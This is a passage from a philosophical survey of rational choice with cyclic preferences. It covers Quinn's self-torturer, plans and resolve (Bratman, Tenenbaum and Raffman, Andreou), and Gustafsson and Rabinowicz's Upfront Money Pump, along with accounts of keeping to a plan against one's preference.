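Quinn's answer was that the self-torturer should be resolute, choosing a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keeping to it. White reports that Quinn held that a reasonable strategy still binds the agent later if it was based on correct predictions of all the facts, including the agent's preferences.

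To do this, he first needs a way to choose the stopping point. With a limit of 10, the uncovered-choice rule permits any setting from 0 to 20. It excludes each setting above 20 because he prefers 0 both to that setting and to everything he likes less than that setting. It permits 15, even though he prefers 0, because he prefers 15 to some settings, such as 5, that he prefers to 0.

In 1996 Erik Carlson proposed a stricter rule, which White describes. Under this rule, the self-torturer plans to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. He stops at setting 10 if the limit is 10, at 9 if it is 9, and at 99 if it is 99. Unlike backward induction, the rule gives a stopping point that depends on how much pain he will accept for the money and doesn't change when a setting is added at the top of the dial.

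Real people could hardly state their limit so exactly. For them, Carlson suggested comparing settings at wider intervals, an idea from Quinn. In White's example, the man considers only 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he finds that 300 is better than every lower setting on this list, but 350 is worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. He should use the smallest intervals at which he can still make such a judgement.

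Keeping to the plan is harder. When he reaches setting 10 he will prefer 11, and he would likewise prefer the next setting at any other stopping point below 1,000. He has to resist only once if a refusal ends the offers, but if he gets 1,000 weekly offers regardless, he must refuse 990 of them. On the last occasion, he can't tell himself that accepting would lead to further steps.

The uncovered-choice rule doesn't require him to stop at 10 either. Applied only to the settings he can still reach, it permits anything from 10 to 30. If he then planned to stop at 30 and got there, it would permit anything up to 50. To keep him from drifting upwards, his original plan must still influence his choice after he has carried out its first ten steps.

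### Bratman on plans and regret

Michael Bratman tried to explain why a plan should count without accepting everything McClennen and Gauthier said about resolve. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, sets out Bratman's "no-regret condition", which is met if, at the plan's end, you would be glad if you had kept to it and would regret it if you had abandoned it. You should then normally keep to the plan even if you would now prefer not to.

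Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* describes Bratman's example of Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a book. After the first beer she prefers a second, but she knows that this preference will soon pass and that she would later regret the drink, so she should keep to one beer. In the toxin case, by contrast, the agent won't regret not drinking the toxin once the money is in the bank, so Bratman thinks it rational to abandon the plan to drink it.

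Unlike Ann, whose original preference returns after dinner, the self-torturer prefers 11 to 10 before, during and after the series. If he planned to stop at 10 but stopped at 11, he would have no reason to regret the extra step. Bratman therefore relies on a prediction. He argues that if the self-torturer abandons his plan, he can expect to "follow the slippery slope all the way down" to 1,000, which he would certainly regret.

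This prediction supports a plan to stop at 10, but it supports a plan to stop at 900 equally well, because 900 is also much better than 1,000. The condition may give him a reason to keep a plan he already has, but he still needs something like Carlson's rule to find a good one.

The result also depends on what we predict he would do if he abandoned his plan. Suppose that a refusal ends the offers and that he would go back to backward induction. If he had planned to stop at 10, taking another step would lead to 21, which he would regret, so he should stay at 10. But if he had planned to stop at 9, taking another step would lead only to 10, which he prefers, so the no-regret condition would give him no reason to keep to his plan. On this prediction, the only plans that meet Bratman's condition are plans to stop where the sophisticated chooser would, so the condition is as arbitrary as those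 stopping points.

Holton uses the case of Yuri to raise a further difficulty. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara and commits himself to whichever he is with. It would clearly be rational for him to settle on one of them. But if he is discontented by nature, he will regret either choice, and if he is contented, he will regret neither, so he fails one part of the no-regret condition in both cases. Someone with cyclic preferences can easily resemble the discontented Yuri, since there is always another option they would have preferred.

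According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has since moved away from the idea that rational people sometimes act against their present preferences. In work from 2014 and 2018, he suggested that when rationality requires keeping to a plan, there may also be rational pressure to change the preference that opposes it. The self-torturer would then come to prefer setting 10 to setting 11 once he reached 10. Like McClennen's 1990 proposal, this would make the plan easier to keep by giving up part of his cyclic preferences.

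### Stopping without a plan

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubted that the self-torturer needs a plan at all. In their example, he plans to stop at setting 25, but when he gets there he decides to go one step further and stops at 26. They saw nothing irrational in the change, because both settings are acceptable and he prefers 26. They made the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that the self-torturer pick a stopping point at random from a safe range.

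They also rejected Bratman's prediction. A rational person knows that 1,000 is unacceptable, and so has good reason to expect to stop somewhere before it. (The prediction would be correct for a self-torturer who abandoned his plan and then used backward induction through 1,000 weekly offers, but Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think that a rational person must choose in that way.)

Their own solution begins with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. You have to spend many hours writing, but no particular minute is necessary, and at many moments you would rather read one more newspaper article. If you always did what you preferred at the moment, you would never finish. A rational writer therefore has to write enough, and may write even when something else would seem better for that moment alone. Someone who never finishes has acted irrationally over the whole period, though perhaps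 not at any one moment.

On this view the self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live without too much pain. Suppose he would be content with any setting from 5 to 10 and will get 1,000 weekly offers. He needs to accept between five and ten of them, and for most of that time it doesn't matter which. He could accept the first five, then decide over the next decade whether to accept up to five more. If a refusal ends the offers, he needs to refuse only once, at any setting from 5 to 10.

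Unlike a vague project, the illustration has an exact limit. Once the man has accepted ten offers, he must refuse the rest. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a similar case, in which somebody who means to buy milk on the way home passes seven shops. Any of the shops will do, but after passing six, the person must stop at the seventh. They think the real self-torturer never reaches such a point, because no single step separates a life with acceptable pain from one with unacceptable pain.

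White accepts that the mistake lies in the whole series of choices, but objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain when the permission to refuse applies. Suppose a nearby power plant starts to leak radiation while you are writing an article in your office. You could easily finish the article at home, and staying would probably shorten your life considerably. You need to write often enough, but that doesn't make it reasonable to stay. The obvious explanation is that leaving would greatly help one of your projects without harming the other. But taking the $10,000 also helps one of the self-torturer's projects and makes no appreciable difference to the other, so by the same reasoning it seems he should take every step.

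White also rejects solutions that depend on an actual plan. A self-torturer who advances to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White therefore proposes that he may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. With Carlson's rule and a limit of 10, this allows the step from 9 to 10 but forbids the step from 10 to 11.

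White's view gives up separability, as resolute choice does. At 10, his self-torturer refuses to go on because 11 is worse than 0, although he can no longer return to 0. White defends this by arguing that the self-torturer is responsible for everything he has done since the start. Moving from 10 to 11 would complete the move from 0 to 11, which he knew from the beginning would be a mistake.

The proposal is less useful to someone who has already gone too far. White suggests that the original plans may then no longer matter, although plans from some later date might still count. If the man slipped to 11 and started again from there, Carlson's rule would let him continue to 21.

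### Acceptable and unacceptable settings

Each of these solutions assumes that some stopping points are acceptable and others are not, but it isn't obvious that preferences alone can determine which are which. Suppose we know only that the man prefers each setting to the one below it, and prefers 0 to 1,000. He then prefers each setting to exactly one other, and prefers exactly one other to it, so these preferences give no reason to rank 1,000 as worse than 10.

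Chrisoula Andreou has developed an answer in work published between 2015 and 2023. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Andreou holds that a rational agent has to take account of its "subjective appraisal responses" as well as its preferences. A preference compares options, whereas an appraisal can place a single option in a category, such as good or terrible. The self-torturer may prefer setting 1,000 to setting 999 and still find both terrible. He may also prefer 11 to 10 and find 10 perfectly good. On this account, he can rationally stop at 10 without finding a setting to which he prefers no other.

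With the limit of 10, his preferences contain more information than the loop alone, and the uncovered-choice rule already excludes everything above 20. But what the rule permits changes as he moves up the dial. If he had somehow reached 500, it would permit him to continue to 520. His appraisals need not change, so he could still recognise that 500 was terrible and that he should have stopped long before. But if every setting he could still reach was terrible too, his appraisals would not determine what he should do next.

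Andreou also has to explain where the acceptable settings end. If 300 is acceptable and 301 is not, it is hard to see why, since they feel the same and 301 pays more. If there is no exact boundary, no single step takes the self-torturer from acceptable to unacceptable, and he still needs a plan or enough refusals. This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects can't justify changing the theory of rational choice if they merely give rise to instances of that paradox. Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated this objection. They replied that the self-torturer must also decide at each step whether the money makes up for the added pain, a question that doesn't arise when someone removes grains from a heap. Elson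 thinks this reply fails.

Appraisals are less useful to Mr. S. than to the self-torturer. He probably finds all three posts acceptable, and $60 is too little to make full professor a bad result. His appraisals alone would therefore allow him to pay the dean for the post he started with, and would give him a reason to stop only after the dean had repeated the cycle often enough to make him poor.

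## 2020: a simpler pump that assumes less

The pump with repeated offers works on a sophisticated Mr. S. only if he assumes that he would choose rationally on the remaining visits even after irrationally refusing the dean's first offer. Without that assumption, he can't use backward induction to conclude that he should accept the first offer. Ken Binmore and other game theorists objected to this kind of assumption in the late 1980s, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational choices might become a habit.

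In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty gave a version of the objection that applies before Mr. S. has made any mistake. At the outset, Mr. S. has to predict what he would do on the third visit if he had already refused twice. Two mistakes in a row would be an unlikely coincidence for a rational person, so a more likely explanation is that he was somewhat disposed to choose irrationally. Rabinowicz had suggested that a confident agent could treat past mistakes as isolated slips, but Dougherty pointed out that this doesn't help agents who were never that confident.

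Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose Mr. S. predicts that if he accepts the first offer, he will refuse both later ones and end with C less $20. If he refuses the first, he expects to accept both later ones and end with B less $40. He prefers B less $40, so he refuses. The later refusals would be irrational, but they would come only after he had accepted the first offer, which would also be irrational given his prediction. So he expects to be irrational only if he already has been. He still ends up $40 poorer in a post he likes less than his old one, but he hasn't paid for the post he started with.

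### Paying the dean to go away

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use what they call the Upfront Money Pump to avoid the problem. Mr. S. holds A, and the dean announces a series of three offers that will end as soon as Mr. S. accepts one.

| Node | Offer | Result if he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $20 and keep A | A less $20 | He goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | Swap A for B, free | B | He goes on to node 3 |
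| 3 | Swap A for C, free | C | He keeps A |

Here A− is A minus $20. He prefers A− to B, and C to A−. At node 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At node 2 he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. That makes node 1 a choice between A− and B, so he pays the $20. He could have kept the same contract without paying by saying no three times.

In effect, Mr. S. pays the dean to protect him from his own next choice. Strotz's saver similarly paid for a locked account, and the wife paid the dealer not to approach her husband. But the saver's later self weighs the years differently and the husband has his own tastes, whereas Mr. S. is paying to restrain someone with exactly his own preferences.

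### A proof that needs less trust

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem BI-terminating if, at every node, no further choices follow the move that backward induction prescribes. In the Upfront Money Pump, backward induction prescribes accepting at all three nodes, and accepting ends the offers. The two older pumps are not BI-terminating, since in both Mr. S. accepts the first offer and then faces another.

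For a BI-terminating problem, we can assume much less about Mr. S. He has to be rational at the nodes he can reach without an irrational choice, and at those nodes he has to trust himself to be rational at any others he can reach in the same way. We don't need to assume anything about what he would do after an irrational choice. The proof that he must pay then has two steps.

First, suppose he can reach all three nodes without an irrational choice. At node 3 he would take C. At node 2 he would know this, so refusing B would mean getting C, which he likes less. Refusing B would therefore be irrational, and he couldn't reach node 3 without an irrational choice after all.

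Next, suppose he can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. He would be rational there, and refusing B would be irrational, so he would take B. At node 1 he would know this, so refusing to pay would mean getting B, which he likes less than A−. Refusing to pay would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying is plainly rational if Mr. S. expects to take B after a refusal, and he may well expect this. They are replying to the worry that paying is irrational too, and that Mr. S. goes wrong whatever he does.

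The kind of prediction that let him avoid the older pump doesn't work here. Suppose he expects that if he refuses to pay, he will refuse everything else too and keep A. Refusing to pay then looks better, because he prefers A to A−. But in that case he reaches node 2 by a rational choice, so he must be rational there and will take B, contrary to his prediction.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also tried this style of proof on the pump with repeated offers, but it fails there. They can't rule out that accepting the first offer is irrational, so they can't say what Mr. S. would do after accepting it.

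Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, had proved a similar result for two players. Ann and Bob take turns to end a game or let it continue. If Ann ends it on the first turn, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If Bob ends it on the second, she gets 1 and he gets 4, and if Ann ends it on the third, she gets 4 and he gets 3. The payoffs keep rising in this way. Aumann showed that Ann will end the game on the first turn if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at every node they actually reach. If a later turn were the last they could reach, the player who moved just before it would have done better by stopping. Aumann notes that this assumption isn't always enough to produce the backward induction result in other games.

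### Longer cycles and larger losses

The same method works on a cycle of any length. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep what it has for a small fee, then offers the other members of the cycle in order, starting with the one the agent likes next best after its own.

Quinn's self-torturer would be easy to exploit this way. Suppose his dial is at 0, and he would rather pay a fee to stay there than have setting 1,000 and its $10 million. The manufacturer offers to leave him alone for that fee. If he refuses, it will offer him setting 1,000, then 999, and so on down to 1, each with the usual money, until he accepts one. He would accept setting 1 if it were the last offer, because he prefers it to 0. He would therefore accept setting 2 on the offer before, because he prefers it to 1, and the same reasoning applies to every setting up to 1,000. He expects to end up at 1,000 if he refuses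 to pay, so he pays the fee, which could be large.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a version that takes over a million dollars from an agent whose preferences cycle over only three options. They assume that, whatever two neighbouring options cost, the agent would pay a cent more for the one he prefers. The dean first offers to let Mr. S. keep A for $1,000,000.02. If he refuses, he can have B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. He would accept that last offer, because he prefers C less a cent to A. He would also accept the offer before it, because he would rather have B for two cents than C for one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so he accepts the first, and the dean never has to make the rest of the 100,000,002 offers he announced.

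A professor earning $5,000 a year would be unlikely to keep the same preferences at such prices, but Schick thinks the argument needs only a small loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

### Pumps without backward induction

Others had tried to exploit agents with foresight without using backward induction. In Dougherty's example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. If she accepts all three trades, she again has a pint of each but less money.

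Jones can foresee this and still want to make the first trade. If she refused it and accepted the other two, she would end up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. She would rather have a pint of strawberry than the money and one of those pints of vanilla, so she prefers to accept. She likewise prefers to make each of the other trades whatever she does about the rest, so she doesn't need to predict her later choices.

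Dougherty concedes that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if Jones's preference for another pint doesn't depend on what is already in her freezer. It would not work on Mr. S., who can hold only one post. It also assumes that no choice affects a later one. If accepting the first trade would cause Jones to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse. Dougherty tries to exclude such cases by assuming that Jones's choices don't change her preferences and that she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think this is not enough, because one choice might make her less rational in the next. She might then turn down a trade precisely because she prefers to accept it.

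In *The Pragmatic Stance, Whither Dutch Books and Money Pumps?* (2002), Cantwell argued that preferences are unsound if they could lead to bad results in a relevantly similar situation, even one that never arises. Gustafsson likewise holds that whether somebody is rational shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. In Cantwell's pump, the agent first picks one of three further choices: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. The payments are small enough that it would take the option with a payment every time. So whichever choice it picks, it pays for something it could have had for free. For example, it could have had A instead of A− by picking the third choice and then taking A.

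Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is exploitation. If Mr. S. starts with A and ends with C−, he prefers what he ends up with to what he had, and the dean had to give up C to get the fee. Neither has clearly gained at the other's expense.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz similarly distinguish their pump from Rabinowicz's 2001 tree, in which Mr. S. keeps A and misses three free swaps that would have led to A plus $20. Both trees are BI-terminating. In the 2001 tree, refusing an offer ends the series and completing it earns a bonus, whereas in the 2020 pump, accepting an offer ends the series and the agent pays a fee at the start. In both, Mr. S. finishes $20 short of a result he could have had. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz allow that missing a sure gain may be a problem, but they don't call it exploitation, because Mr. S. keeps everything he began with. Until then, Rabinowicz had believed that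 a scheme to exploit cyclic preferences could not be BI-terminating.

Gustafsson's principle forbids only knowingly paying for what one could have kept by refusing every offer, so it matters whether the missing $20 was ever Mr. S.'s. Gustafsson limits the principle this way because even clearly rational preferences lead to a shortfall in some infinite series of offers. If every shortfall were a sign of irrationality, the money pump argument would condemn those preferences too. Still, Mr. S. might reasonably regret a shortfall equally whether or not the money was ever his.

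### The other ways of choosing

The definitions imply that a myopic Mr. S. pays nothing in the Upfront Money Pump. He compares each offer with A, so he refuses A− and B and then accepts C, a post he prefers to his old one. The sophisticated Mr. S. pays only because he looks ahead. The pump with repeated offers takes $60 from both, so the newer pump exploits fewer kinds of chooser, though it relies on a weaker assumption.

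A naive Mr. S. is safe too. The uncovered-choice rule excludes A− at the start, so he refuses to pay. He may then take B. If he doesn't, he will take C at the last node, even if he had planned to keep A.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, need two trees for the same reason. They consider people who care whether they know the odds of a bet, and whose preferences need not be cyclic. Such a person may prefer bet X to bet Y while knowing that, once they learn whether some claim is true, they will prefer Y either way. A sophisticated person who holds X with a small loss attached will accept a further loss to avoid learning about the claim, because they would then swap X for Y. A myopic or naive person would refuse the further loss, so Elga and Gustafsson use a second tree, in which the person starts with a slightly improved version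 of Y, trades it for the reduced X, and later trades that for plain Y.

Arif Ahmed's rule forbids any step that might lead to a result ruled out at the start, so it also forbids Mr. S. to pay the $20. Gustafsson objects that the proof still applies to Mr. S., whose refusal is therefore irrational given his preferences. Ahmed has replied that an agent who follows the rule still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant to whether the preferences are rational, but he also offers a pump that works even on an agent who follows the rule.

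In Mr. S.'s case, the pump starts with a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each post. For $20, the dean will let him keep the ticket and make no further offer. If Mr. S. refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $40, the post he prefers to the one he has won. If he would accept that offer whichever post he won, refusing now means an equal chance of each post less $40, so he would rather pay the $20. At the start he would have ruled out both results, since he could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. But because both choices now lead to results he would have ruled out, the rule forbids neither choice.

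A resolute Mr. S. with a benign cycle can escape both this pump and the Upfront Money Pump. In the Upfront Money Pump, he can keep A by planning to refuse all three offers, and he needs resolve only at node 3. He prefers A to both A− and B, so as long as he trusts himself to refuse at node 3, he has no reason to accept either of the first two offers. At node 3 he must turn down C, which he prefers to A, even though no further offers could follow. The proof relies on separability here, when it assumes that he would take C because he prefers it to the only other option left. To reject the proof, a defender of resolute choice has to explain how Mr. S. could rationally refuse C.

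## 2022 to 2026: what it means to keep to a plan against one's preference

At the last node of the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. holds A and the dean offers him C for nothing. He prefers C, and no more offers will follow. If he would refuse it anyway, he can keep A without paying. If he wouldn't, he should expect to end up with B if he refuses to pay, so he pays the $20.

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops sounding plausible once someone explains how that last refusal comes about. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all as replies to the money pump argument.

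| Account | What adopting the plan does | What Mr. S. does at the last node |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Leaves his preferences as they were | Keeps A, although he prefers C |
| Revision | Changes his preferences | Keeps A, which he now prefers |
| Constraint | Removes his ability to deviate | Keeps A, because he can't take C |
| Second-order | Engages a preference for being steadfast | Keeps A, although C itself still appeals to him more |
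| Fine-grained | Makes keeping to the plan part of the outcome | Keeps A, because he cares how he got it |
| Conservative | Decides only where he has no preference for leaving the plan | Takes C |

### Turning down what one prefers

On the counter-preferential account, Mr. S. still wants C at the last node but refuses it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou (2022) explains that commitment can seem suspect because it treats some options as "off the table". For example, Andreou's commitment to teaching a morning class excludes lifting weights instead. The commitment seems redundant if teaching is the better option anyway, and irrational if it isn't.

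This dilemma has little force against Mr. S at the start of the pump, because whichever of his four possible results he chooses, he prefers another. But by the last node only A and C remain, and he prefers C.

Gustafsson's objection applies to that moment. A full description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. If Mr. S. has considered rank, salary and everything else that matters to him, and still prefers C, he has no further reason to choose A.

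David Gauthier answers by comparing A with what Mr. S. would have had without the plan. Mr. S. would have paid the dean at the first node, and would now hold A less $20. Following the plan gives him A, so he does better than if he had never adopted it. The same comparison supports drinking Kavka's toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

Gustafsson allows that this reasoning may be compelling when Mr. S. adopts the plan. But at the last node the alternative to A is C, and Mr. S. can no longer end up with A less $20. Even if he could, comparing A and C with that outcome would give him no reason to choose A over C, because he prefers both to it. Gauthier has to add that it matters which of the two Mr. S. planned for, and a defender of separability will deny that.

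Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, defends resolute choice differently. Anyone who calls the cycle benign already accepts that Mr. S. may choose A from all four results, as the uncovered-choice rule permits, although he prefers C to A. Thoma suggests applying the rule to a whole series of choices, so that an agent with cyclic preferences must not foreseeably end up with a covered option. This will sometimes require choosing the less preferred of two options, but Thoma finds that no more troubling than what the rule already requires in a single choice among many options.

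In the Upfront Money Pump, the only covered result is A less $20. Mr. S. must therefore refuse to pay, but he may then aim for any of the three posts. To get any one of them, he must choose against his preference exactly once, at a different node for each post.

| Result he aims for | Where he needs resolve | What he turns down |
|---|---|---|
| B | Node 1 | A less $20, which he prefers to B |
| C | Node 2 | B, which he prefers to C |
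| A | Node 3 | C, which he prefers to A |

So a defender of resolute choice doesn't have to rely on Mr. S. refusing at the last node. He could exercise all his resolve at the first node by refusing to pay, and then take B. This avoids exploitation, but he ends up with something he likes less than what the dean was selling.

Gustafsson objects generally to rules for whole series of choices. He argues that if a series is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the series must be irrational. Nobody can make all the choices at once, so a rule that condemned only the series would give no guidance at any particular moment. Thoma's rule can meet this demand here, because paying is a single choice that ends the series. The disagreement is about which outcomes Mr. S. should consider when deciding whether to pay. Under backward induction, he should compare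 A less $20 only with B, the result he expects if he refuses, while under Thoma's rule he should also consider A, which he could reach but doesn't expect to.

### Changing the preference

On the revision account, which McClennen gave in 1990, adopting the plan makes Mr. S. prefer A to everything the dean will offer. He already prefers A to B and to A less $20, so only his preference for C over A has to change. He would then keep A at the last node. Because he can foresee this, he has no reason to accept either earlier offer.

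Gustafsson thinks the money-pump argument succeeds even though the pump fails. He distinguishes money pumps, which are schemes to get someone's money, from money-pump arguments, which are meant to show that the victim's preferences are irrational. If Mr. S. has to adopt other preferences to avoid the pump, his original ones still look irrational. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He doesn't object to people changing their minds, and those who do so to avoid a pump seem to him to have learned the argument's lesson.

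The change that saves Mr. S. from this dean may also be too small to count as a repair. Suppose he comes to prefer A to C only slightly, and would still take C over A less $20. Then he has another cycle:

A less $20 ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A less $20

He is safe while he holds A. But if he held A less $20, a second dean could run the same pump on the new cycle. To remove the cycle, he would have to prefer A to C by enough that losing $20 would not change his preference.

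A defender might reply that Mr. S. needs the new preference only while the dean is making offers. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that agents could escape pumps by adjusting their preferences temporarily and otherwise keeping their cycles. This would frustrate a desire for dispositions to choose that are stable over time and across contexts. On Thoma's view, an instrumental case for avoiding cycles therefore applies only to agents who have that desire. If Mr. S. doesn't, he could prefer A to C on the day of the dean's offers and go back to preferring C the next morning.

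Gustafsson's argument includes a principle that blocks this reply. It says that a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. The idea is that whether an agent is rational can't depend on luck. If that is right, dropping the cycle when the dean calls doesn't help the agent, because the cycle is already irrational if he would need to drop it then.

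The principle is easiest to accept if one thinks of preferences as fixed judgements. Cyclic preferences then resemble contradictory beliefs about train times, which are confused even on days when one stays at home. Thoma instead treats preferences as summaries of more basic desires, which may fit more than one ranking. Mr. S. wants both rank and money, but these desires may not settle whether another $1,000 makes up for falling from full to assistant professor. If they don't, he could prefer C to A or A to C without misrepresenting anything he cares about, and he would lose nothing by switching.

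This answers Gustafsson, but it weakens the case for defending the cycle. If preferring A to C would suit Mr. S. just as well, he could adopt that preference permanently, and deans could no longer exploit him. The reply also doesn't work for the coffee drinker, who can taste that three lumps are sweeter than one and likes the sweetness. A drinker who came to prefer one lump just for the duration of a money pump would be giving up a real taste.

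### What it costs to bind oneself

On the constraint account, adopting the plan itself makes Mr. S. unable to accept B or C. Gustafsson objects that deciding to do something doesn't take away the ability to do otherwise. Even people who are certain to keep to a plan seem able to abandon it, and they also feel able to when they plan.

Real restraints exist, such as the locked account that Strotz's saver pays for. But she has to open the account in addition to making a plan, and a bank has to offer it.

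Gustafsson argues that such a device is another option and so belongs in the decision tree, just as the tree for Ulysses has a branch for the ropes. He makes the same point about revision. If Mr. S. can refuse the first offer with or without changing his preferences, those are two options. The original pump includes neither the device nor the revision, so neither is a way to escape it, and if we add one to the tree, we can also attach a price to it.

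Suppose the dean asks only $1 to end his offers, and a lawyer charges 20 cents for a contract that holds Mr. S. to A. If Mr. S. refuses both, he expects to take B. He prefers A less 20 cents to A less $1, and prefers either to B, so he hires the lawyer. If the lawyer charged $1.20, he would pay the dean instead.

In both cases Mr. S. pays for a post he could have kept for free. A lawyer who charges 20 cents offers the same protection from later choices as the dean, for less money. Mr. S. would keep A at no cost only if the contract were free, and Gustafsson can describe a case in which it isn't.

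So far the lawyer has offered Mr. S. only a contract that holds him to A. If the lawyer also offers contracts for B and C at the same price, Mr. S. has to decide which to buy, and his preferences form a cycle again. Assume that these small charges never reverse his preference between two posts.

| What he does at the start | Result | Results he prefers to it | Does the uncovered-choice rule permit it? |
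|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the dean | A less $1 | A less 20¢, C less 20¢ | No |
| Binds himself to A | A less 20¢ | C less 20¢ | Yes |
| Binds himself to B | B less 20¢ | B, A less 20¢, A less $1 | No |
| Binds himself to C | C less 20¢ | B, B less 20¢ | Yes |
| Pays nobody | B | A less 20¢, A less $1 | Yes |

Without a lawyer, a sophisticated Mr. S. had an easy choice between A less $1 and B. With one, he prefers binding himself to A over going on unbound, going on unbound over binding himself to C, and binding himself to C over binding himself to A. If his cycle is vicious, he can't rationally choose any of the three. If it is benign, he can avoid paying the dean, but only by using the uncovered-choice rule, which he would also have needed if he had relied on resolve.

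If the lawyer charged $1.20 for a contract, the rule would permit Mr. S. to pay the dean, bind himself to C, or continue without binding himself. The dean could be certain of his dollar only if the lawyer's fee were so high that Mr. S. preferred A less $1 even to C less the fee.

Some restraints have no downside unless one breaks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that somebody who hates breaking promises could promise a concerned friend to save for retirement. Mr. S. could promise a friend that he will keep A. If he would mind breaking his word more than he would like the extra salary, he will refuse C at the last node and can ignore the earlier offers. He pays nothing, but choosing C now also means breaking a promise, so this too is a different tree. Gustafsson needs only one possible tree in which Mr. S. has no such friend.

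The argument about price applies only when adopting a plan changes what Mr. S. prefers or what he is able to do. On the counter-preferential account, adopting a plan changes neither. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in his pumps is available, which means that the agent could follow it intentionally. Refusing all three offers is therefore already one of Mr. S.'s available plans, and he pays nothing to adopt it. Since Gustafsson grants that the last refusal is possible, the objection to this plan has to be that the last refusal would be irrational.

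### Caring how one got there

On the second-order account, one of McClennen's 1997 suggestions, Mr. S. would still like C better than A as a post, but would care more about being someone who keeps to plans.

Gustafsson replies that if steadfastness matters to Mr. S., it should already be part of his overall preferences, which are what the axioms of decision theory apply to. The fine-grained account, on which outcomes include whether he kept to his plan, then replaces the second-order one. At the last node, Mr. S. prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having abandoned it", so he keeps A without acting against any preference.

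This account needs a limit on how finely people may describe outcomes, or else they could use it to excuse any choice. A man who paid the dean every morning for a year could say that he prefers A-after-paying-on-a-Tuesday to A. Gustafsson sets the limit by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

Gustafsson applies this test to an example of Mark Machina's. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers that Abigail have the treat. She seems to be letting the past coin toss influence her choice. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, and that it is rational to do so. Abigail getting the treat fairly is therefore a different outcome from Abigail getting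 it unfairly, and the mother doesn't need to consider earlier parts of the decision tree.

In his view, keeping to a plan fails the same test. Any reasons Mr. S. had for planning to refuse C no longer apply when C is the last offer, and having made the plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it. Even when he made the plan, Mr. S. preferred C to A, setting the plan itself aside.

Robert Nozick's idea of symbolic utility, which the encyclopedia also covers, suggests one reason for caring about keeping to a plan. An action can stand for other actions, and people may reasonably respond to what it stands for as well as what it causes. Mr. S. might see taking C as giving up on every plan he has ever made. If taking C would also weaken his future resolve, the case is simpler, because he would be comparing A with C plus a weaker will. Gustafsson could accept that as a real difference between the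 outcomes.

Gustafsson admits that restricting what people may rationally care about departs from a purely formal decision theory. He allows the coffee drinker to prefer less sugar in cups that taste the same, so he should explain why Mr. S. may not prefer to have kept his resolutions. But even if Mr. S. may care about this, the fine-grained account does little to defend cyclic preferences. Mr. S. is protected because, on that account, he does not prefer what he would get by taking C. An agent who cared only about the posts and the money would still have the original cyclic preferences and would not be protected.

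Mr. S. might instead care about not being money pumped. In the Upfront Money Pump, this can matter only at the first node, because nobody asks him for money after that. He would compare "A less $20, having been pumped" with "B, not having been pumped", and might prefer B. Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational too. Being pumped is bad because one could have kept A for free, but Mr. S. already expects that he won't keep A. He should therefore treat the loss of A like a sunk cost.

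That reasoning is less convincing at the first node than it would be later. In the standard pump, by the time Mr. S. considers the third trade, he has already lost the chance to keep A for free. At the start of the Upfront Money Pump, he still holds A and will lose it only if he later chooses to. This cost is sunk only if his later choices are beyond his control, which a resolute chooser denies.

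### Plans that decide only open questions

On the less demanding conservative account, an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to do something else. This doesn't help Mr. S., who prefers C at the last node, but it can help people whose preferences have gaps.

The encyclopedia's example is Kay, who can't rank a beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, but can't rank either against the course. Suppose she has booked the seven-day holiday, swaps it for the course, and can then swap the course for six days at the beach. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with a holiday one day shorter and nothing in return, though neither swap went against her preferences. On the conservative account, if she planned to take the course, she keeps it, because she doesn't prefer the shorter holiday to it.

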